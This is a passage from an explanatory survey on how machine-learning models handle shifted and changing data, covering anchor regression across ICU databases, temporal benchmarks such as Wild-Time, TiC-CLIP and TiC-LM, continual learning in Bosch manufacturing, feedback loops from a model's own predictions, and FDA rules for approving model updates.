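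Rubachev and colleagues found a similar divergence in real tabular data. They assembled eight large datasets, on subjects such as flight delays, bank fraud and web search, and increased the training data from 10,000 examples to about ten million. In-domain and out-of-domain performance mostly improved together at first. On several tasks, however, neural networks tuned on data like the training data got worse on the shifted data beyond roughly a million examples, while their in-domain performance continued to improve.

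When they tuned the same networks on data from the shifted distribution instead, performance there generally held steady or improved. Tree ensembles showed the same tendency more weakly. Model size seems to be part of the reason, because in-domain tuning increasingly favoured larger networks, which brought little or no consistent benefit under shift. Accuracy on the line therefore depends on the amount of data and how developers choose a model, as well as on the two domains.

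### Intensive care on three continents

The most substantial evidence in favour of a causal idea comes from medicine. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combined nine databases covering 400,000 intensive-care patients from the United States, Europe and China. The hospitals differed in equipment, treatment policies, record-keeping and the kinds of patient they admitted.

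Differences in treatment policy show why causal reasoning might help. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so in every hospital. Doctors give them mainly to very ill patients, so their use predicts death, but the strength of that link depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. Anchor regression, which penalises errors that differ systematically between the training domains, discourages models from relying on links that vary in this way, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the true causes.

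Londschien and colleagues used it to predict blood levels of creatinine and lactate, and the related emergencies of acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. They tested the linear method and a new version built from decision trees, for which the theorems do not hold. They trained on six databases, leaving each out in turn as a test. They used three more only for testing because they were so different: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.

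With trees, the penalty lowered the squared error for creatinine by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version lowered the error by 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, a measure of how well the model finds the rare positive cases improved by about 1% in some databases and by about 4% at the children's hospital. Other databases showed no gain.

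The researchers also converted these small percentages into numbers of patients. They trained models only on patients from the target hospital and counted how many patients it took to match the external model. In several databases, matching the improved external model took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one. Error falls slowly once a model has been trained on many patients, so even a 1% improvement can require much more data. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved model there.

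Most of these gains are the best possible, because γ, the setting that determines the penalty's strength, was chosen using the target hospital's results. In practice, γ has to be guessed. Choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 (no penalty) and 4, which is reasonable for similar hospitals but too low for the most different ones. The theory suggests setting γ from the expected size of the shift, but the best value also depended on an unrelated setting, the strength of the usual penalty on large weights. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced the best γ in the linear model by a factor of about ten, and the researchers cannot explain why.

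The method was less sensitive to the choice of anchor. It helped even when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, which violate an assumption of the theory because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay. This is encouraging for users, but it makes it less certain that the gains come from the causal reasoning behind the method.

Labels from the new hospital were often more useful than any penalty. For the linear model, Londschien and colleagues combined the two sources by minimising

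(squared error on the new patients) + α·‖β − β_external‖²,

where β stands for the new weights. With a single input of variance 1, the result is an average of the local and the external slope, in which the local one counts in proportion to the number of new observations n and the external one in proportion to α. If the external slope is 1, the local one 2, n = 50 and α = 100, the refitted slope is (50 × 2 + 100 × 1)/150 = 1.33. For trees, they kept the questions that divide the patients and updated only the predicted values.

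| Labelled patients from the new hospital | Best approach |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the external model unchanged |
| A moderate number | Refit the external model |
| Very many | Train on local patients alone |

For five of the six training databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once data from 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

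*CAFE* (2026) also reports a favourable result, using census data from the same survey as four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. It uses an approximate causal graph to guide a program that combines existing variables into new ones. When its models moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, they kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their original performance. A method guided by correlations did worse than a model with the unprocessed variables in two of these three tests. The result is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding because the graph influences which combinations the program tries but does not restrict the model to direct causes. The share of performance kept is a weaker measure than accuracy on the new data, since a model can keep a higher share by starting from a lower level.

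Nastl and Hardt themselves mention promising results on images by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024). *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* uses an assumed causal graph to decide which parts of a representation should be independent. The reported successes include recognising wild animals in the Terra Incognita dataset.

### Broad pretraining as a rival explanation

A model may also become more robust simply by learning from more varied data. If a network has seen cows on beaches, in stables and in snow, grass is no longer a reliable shortcut for recognising them. The varied training data may also already include examples from the domain that was meant to be new.

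Most comparisons on DomainBed already include some of this effect, because the networks start from weights trained on ImageNet. A strong score for ordinary training on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that the usual procedure may leak information about the test domain, and proposes training from scratch or pretraining without labels.

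Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, on the subsets that OODSelect had found, without training them on the benchmarks. The negative correlations disappeared. Across these models, accuracy on the selected images rose with accuracy on the original training domains, with correlations of 0.62 on VLCS, 0.94 on chest X-rays and 1.00 on tissue slides.

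Salaudeen and colleagues reject the idea that this is a success for broad pretraining, because the test no longer compares an old domain with a new one. The models had not trained on the particular domains whose shortcuts caused the trouble, so both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, both may have been familiar, because many of these datasets are public and could have been in the pretraining data.

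Vision-language models also rely on spurious associations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether further training can stop this. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on questions in which a misleading association suggests the wrong answer. They used some types of association only for testing and varied the share of misleading examples in the training data from none to all.

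As that share rose, both models became more accurate on misleading questions, including types they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary ones. In correcting one bias, the models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer. Both are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller now. Still, the result shows that these models relied on spurious patterns after pretraining on varied images, and that training on more examples did not remove this reliance without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

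In intensive care, pretraining and causal methods have given similar benefits. Londschien and colleagues compare their results with those of Burger and colleagues, who trained a large general model on data from many of the same hospitals. At a new hospital, that model was also as useful as data from several thousand local patients. Quadrupling the external data improved it about as much as doubling the local data. A developer with access to many hospitals can therefore gain from scale without knowing any causal structure, but the amount of data needed grows quickly.

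Pretrained models for tables offer a cleaner test, because some learn from artificial tables and cannot have memorised the target domain. These models receive the training examples as part of their input and predict new cases without changing their weights. Rubachev and colleagues found that recent versions, such as TabPFN v3.5 and Kumo, improved more consistently than earlier ones as they received more examples, even under natural shift. On tasks with stronger shifts, adding examples closer to the test data raised accuracy, but performance on the shifted data still declined as the number of older examples grew.

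## Tests on data that change over the years

A model that works at every hospital today may fail at all of them in five years. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the actual incidence.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

To measure such a decline, researchers choose a date, train on data from before it and test on data from after it. A random split puts examples from every year into both the training and test sets, so the model is tested on the same years it was trained on.

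A random split can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose weekly measurements are exact in the earlier example, where the average severity of an infection in a region changes each week by a random amount with variance 1. If the split holds out one week, the model can average the weeks before and after it, which gives an expected squared error of 0.5. The best forecast of a future week is this week's value, which has an expected squared error of 1 for next week and 26 for a week half a year ahead.

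Information from the future can also leak in while researchers prepare the data. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) left out a standard quality filter for web pages because the filter was trained on pages from all months. They also removed duplicate pages only within each month, so that no decision about older data depended on newer data.

CLEAR, the collection of dated Flickr photographs on which Lanzillota and colleagues compared joint and independent learners, comes with a similar rule. Its makers recommend always testing a model on photographs from the period just after its training data, then using those photographs for training.

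### Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues assembled five datasets for six tasks. In one task, models train on American school yearbook portraits from before 1970 and are tested on whether they can tell a student's gender in later ones. In another, they train on satellite images from 2002–2015 and are tested on recognising land use in images from 2016–2017. Two tasks use hospital records up to 2013 for training. One is to predict whether later patients will return within 15 days, and the other is to predict whether they will die in hospital. The last two tasks are to sort news headlines and the titles of scientific preprints by subject.

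The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths, where it gives the AUC multiplied by 100. Fine-tuning and EWC went through the training years in order.

| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | IRM, later years | Fine-tuning, later years | EWC, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Land use | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
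| Return to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

Models trained in the ordinary way lost between 4 and 18.5 points, or 11.5 on average. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Yao and colleagues chose only datasets in which accuracy fell substantially, so these losses are not an estimate of how much models usually decline.

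None of the 13 methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. IRM, which treated each window of several consecutive years as a domain, scored higher than ordinary training on yearbook portraits and deaths. But on those two tasks, the results of ordinary training had standard deviations of 6 and 9 points between runs, so IRM's leads could be due to chance. On preprints, IRM scored 10 points lower than ordinary training.

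The preprint data suggest why invariance can be the wrong goal. The phrase "neural network attack" used to indicate a paper on computer security, but it gradually became more common in machine learning. A predictor that must be equally valid in all past years should ignore the phrase, while one that follows the latest years can learn its new meaning. This is consistent with the gain of about 4 points from fine-tuning. On land use, however, the same bias towards recent years came with a loss of about 10 points.

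These results are limited evidence about the benefit of updating a model in use, because the continual learners in the main test stopped training at the same date as the other methods. In a second version, Yao and colleagues updated the models at every period and tested them on the next few. Most conclusions stayed the same, although continual learners did better relative to invariance methods on land use, headlines and preprints than they had in the main test.

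A model's age also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy. The yearbook models, trained on photographs from before 1970, were more accurate on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

Choosing how much weight to give each past period can help. Jeong and colleagues estimate the weights by checking which mixture of earlier periods best predicts simple averages in the next one. A final round of fine-tuning on the yearbook portraits with these weights consistently improved models trained with a range of the Wild-Time methods. The weights also beat standard choices, such as weighting all data equally, in predicting stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides.

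### Nine years of captioned images

Wild-Time's datasets are small compared with those used to train today's general models, which draw on much of the public web. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) studied how to keep such models up to date, using CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Their largest dataset has 12.7 billion captioned images from 2014 to 2022, grouped into seven yearly steps. Two smaller datasets, from Flickr and Reddit, have four steps each.

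They first measured how well existing models handled newer data. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate than more recently trained models at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19, but it was only about 1% for recognising everyday object categories, and there was no such gap for images from Flickr. On standard robustness tests, OpenAI's models had appeared slightly more robust than the newer ones.

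Garg and colleagues then compared ways to update a model every year. If one update takes an amount of computation C, then T updates take TC. Retraining from scratch on all data so far, with a budget that grows with the data, takes

C + 2C + … + TC = T(T + 1)C/2,

which is (T + 1)/2 times as much. For seven yearly steps the ratio is 4, and for four steps it is 2.5. The saving therefore depends on how many updates the comparison includes.

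The next table shows results for a middle-sized version of the largest dataset. The first accuracy is for the final model on ImageNet. The others are the percentage of cases in which a model picked the correct match between image and caption, averaged over the models from all seven years.

| Yearly update | Computation | ImageNet | Earlier years | Current year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
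| New data only | 1× | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| New data and a small sample from each past year | 1× | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| All data so far | 1× | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| All data so far, longer training | 1.5× | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retraining from scratch | 4× | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Replay almost matched retraining and, when it included the longer training, used about 2.7 times less computation. It mainly preserved accuracy on earlier years and on ImageNet. On later years, all five rules scored within a point of one another, so neither replay nor full retraining prepared the model much better for later data.

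The Flickr dataset helps separate the benefit of keeping old weights from the benefit of keeping old data, which Lanzillota and colleagues' comparison could not do. With the same computation per year, a model that kept its weights but trained only on new data reached 17.3% on ImageNet. One that restarted from scratch each year with all the data reached 5.2%, and one that kept both its weights and the old data reached 29.3%. Restarting did so badly partly because one year's computation was too little to train a good model from scratch.

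Using an old model to select new data can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a filter based on existing CLIP models favours older images. On the largest version of the dataset, this filter raised accuracy on standard tests by 6% but lowered accuracy at matching time-stamped images to their captions by more than 5%.

### Which subjects gain from replay

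Li and colleagues ran a similar study on text, but updated the model much more often. They used 114 collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They devoted either a quarter or half of the total training of a three-billion-parameter language model to the first collection and divided the rest equally among the other 113. They compared this model with seven models trained from scratch, one for roughly every two years of the period.

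The table shows how much worse each method predicted text than a model trained on all the collections. The differences are in log perplexity, so 0.01 means about 1% higher perplexity, and a negative number means the method did better than that model. *Tokens* are the pieces of words that the models read in training.

| Update rule | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
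|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with smaller steps over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay with smaller steps nearly matched retraining on earlier months and did better on current and later ones, while using 2.6 times less computation. Part of this advantage comes from the schedule, because the retrained model was up to two years old when a new month's data arrived. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens up to the same date, the one trained from scratch was better. Continual training is therefore most attractive to a developer who needs a usable model every month.

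Giving every past month an equal share of the training text works badly in a long sequence, because by the last update less than 1% of the text is new. Garg and colleagues had recommended replaying all old data, but their sequence had only seven steps.

On data from later months, the model trained without replaying older data did best, though only by about 1%. Whether replay helped depended much more on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on dated answers from question-and-answer websites and on successive versions of the manuals for two programming libraries. The table uses the same measure for the current period.

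| Subject | New data only | Half new, half old | Effect of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | Better |
| Manual for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | Better |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | Worse |
| Manual for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | Worse |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the collections from before 2016 contained the most useful material on it. NumPy dates from 1995 and also appears most in the older pages. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay uses training time on pages written before PyTorch existed. How far back the replayed data should go therefore depends on the subject, and any fixed share of old data is a compromise for a model that covers all of them. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the share over time and keeping only the most useful old pages.

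These results measure how well fairly small models predict text. Li and colleagues had difficulty finding dated tests of accuracy that gave a clear signal for models of this size, so it is unclear whether a 3% improvement in perplexity means more correct answers.

### New products at Bosch

Replay should matter most when old conditions continue alongside new ones, as they often do in factories. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies this situation at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. A model has to predict maintenance needs for each new configuration without getting worse on earlier ones still in operation. The machines generate so much sensor data that storing it all and repeatedly retraining the model is often infeasible.

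The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which chooses a decision that remains acceptable even if the predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared continual learning with plain fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines.

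A 40% reduction in cost can come from a modest improvement in prediction. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a failure costs $25,000, preventive maintenance $5,000 and a false alarm $500. Suppose that 20 machines are about to fail. A model that catches 16 of them and raises 40 false alarms leads to a cost of

4 × $25,000 + 16 × $5,000 + 40 × $500 = $200,000.

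Catching all 20 with the same number of false alarms would cost $120,000, which is 40% less. The Bosch result does not mean the model made 40% fewer errors, but it is still commercially important.

The study appears to be a replay of real maintenance records rather than a live trial, since a factory could hardly run so many rival models on the same machines at once. In a replay, nobody services a machine because of a prediction, so researchers have to infer from the records what would have happened and calculate the savings from that. The result is still among the strongest evidence for continual learning on natural data, because the changes were real and knowledge of the old configurations was worth keeping.

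Two more studies from 2026 use industrial data. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) predicts the measurements of silicon wafers from production process data. It keeps the main model stable and updates two small adapters after each wafer. In tests on later data from two real datasets, this approach had the best average rank among methods with and without updating.

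*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in product images, presents components one after another. Results depend on the order and makeup of the tasks as well as on the detector. The sequences do not include new inspection cameras, changing quality standards or gradual changes in labelling, and the paper warns that a good score does not prove a system is ready for use.

### Evidence from systems in use

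The clearest live test of updating would randomly assign customers, patients or machines to an updated model or a frozen copy of the same model over the same period. Few published studies do anything similar.

Continuous training is easiest to try in recommendation and advertising systems, because clicks show within seconds whether a prediction was right. In 2022, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that continuous training improved an advertising model's predictions in a live experiment, compared with training in batches. The four medical systems that Kopanitsa followed were never updated, so they don't test whether continuous training helps in medicine.

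*CARE* (2026) reports live comparisons of a customer-service model for meal deliveries. Its developers released several versions and compared each only with the existing model in the same period, because customers' requests and the surrounding software kept changing. Comparing versions across different months would have mixed the effects of these changes with the effect of the update.

In one period, customer satisfaction was higher with the new model than with the existing one by 4.3 points for late deliveries and 5.9 points for food quality, but lower by 3.3 points for refunds. These differences are only indicative because there were few ratings for each type of request. The savings were clearer, as full replacement would lower the cost per service order by 70.5%. Because the existing model was a different system, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of repeated updates.

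Companies that provide language models keep them current mainly by retraining them, giving them access to newer documents (*retrieval*), or saving notes from earlier conversations. Retrieval is often the quickest because a new document can influence answers as soon as it is added, without any change to the model's weights.

*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that has run on a Bosch production line for eight months. It answers maintenance questions using a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), which the plant's staff extend using reports of errors and gaps. Users flagged 529 of 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers. If users noticed only half of the errors, the true rate would be 7.5%.

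The knowledge graph is structured, but it stores facts about machines rather than a learned encoding of hidden factors. The error rate does not show how much the graph or the updates contributed. None of these live results comes from comparing a disentangled, object-centric or causal model with an ordinary one on data that have changed.

Researchers have so far tested causal models for maintenance away from the production line. In *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, a causal model reduced costs by 66.4% on a dataset of machine-tool failures, compared with 70.8% for a random forest, a standard method. However, the causal model could help explain why a machine failed. The paper leaves tests on operational data and continual updating to future work.

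### When predictions change the records

A model in use can influence the data used to train its next version. Suppose that 100 machines vibrate strongly and that 80 of them would fail without maintenance. The model flags all 100, engineers service them, and only 20 fail. Updating the model on these records would lower its estimated risk for a strongly vibrating machine from 80% to 20%. If engineers service only machines with an estimated risk above 50%, they would no longer service strongly vibrating ones, and 80 of the next 100 would fail. The same can happen in a hospital, where successful treatment can make a warning sign look harmless.

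More frequent updating does not solve this problem, because the records correctly describe what happened after maintenance. The model needs to estimate what would happen with and without maintenance, which is a causal question. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) estimates the effect of maintenance on each machine from records of similar machines. On data from more than 4,000 maintenance contracts, its schedules were more accurate and cost less than schedules based on ordinary prediction or a single schedule for all machines.

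Unlike the invariance methods, this use of causal learning aims to predict the result of an action, and it can be valuable even if the data never shift. It needs data on some comparable machines that engineers did not service. If engineers always follow the model's warnings, the records eventually contain no such cases, and the company may have to leave a few low-risk machines unserviced to keep learning.

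People can also corrupt updates on purpose. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in March 2016, after users had coordinated to make it post offensive messages. Fast learning increases this risk, because a rule that follows real changes quickly also gives more weight to each false report. In the example of weekly severity, the best rule moved the estimate 27% of the way towards each new observation. A single false report that is off by 10 therefore shifts the estimate by 2.7, compared with 0.2 if the estimate were an average of 50 weeks.

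### Approving updates

One safeguard is to test every update before release. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system in which a retrained model must first pass a test on past data. This helps because factories change in several ways at once. Tools wear gradually and change abruptly when replaced, and a new batch of material can alter the process without warning. According to the paper, few manufacturing systems manage a model's whole life, from training to replacement.

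Medical software also faces legal limits. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, as part of a *predetermined change control plan*. Its guidance of December 2024 on software that uses AI asks for three things:

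- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a plan could allow a manufacturer to retrain a pneumonia detector on images from new scanners if the new version passes a specified test. The manufacturer could not use that plan to start detecting a different disease.

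This approach suits periodic retraining better than a model that changes after every patient, because each new version needs a test. The test can also become outdated. If doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia, a model that has correctly learned it will score worse on images labelled under the old one, and the safeguard may block an update that patients need. The manufacturer therefore has to keep collecting newly labelled cases for testing as well as training.
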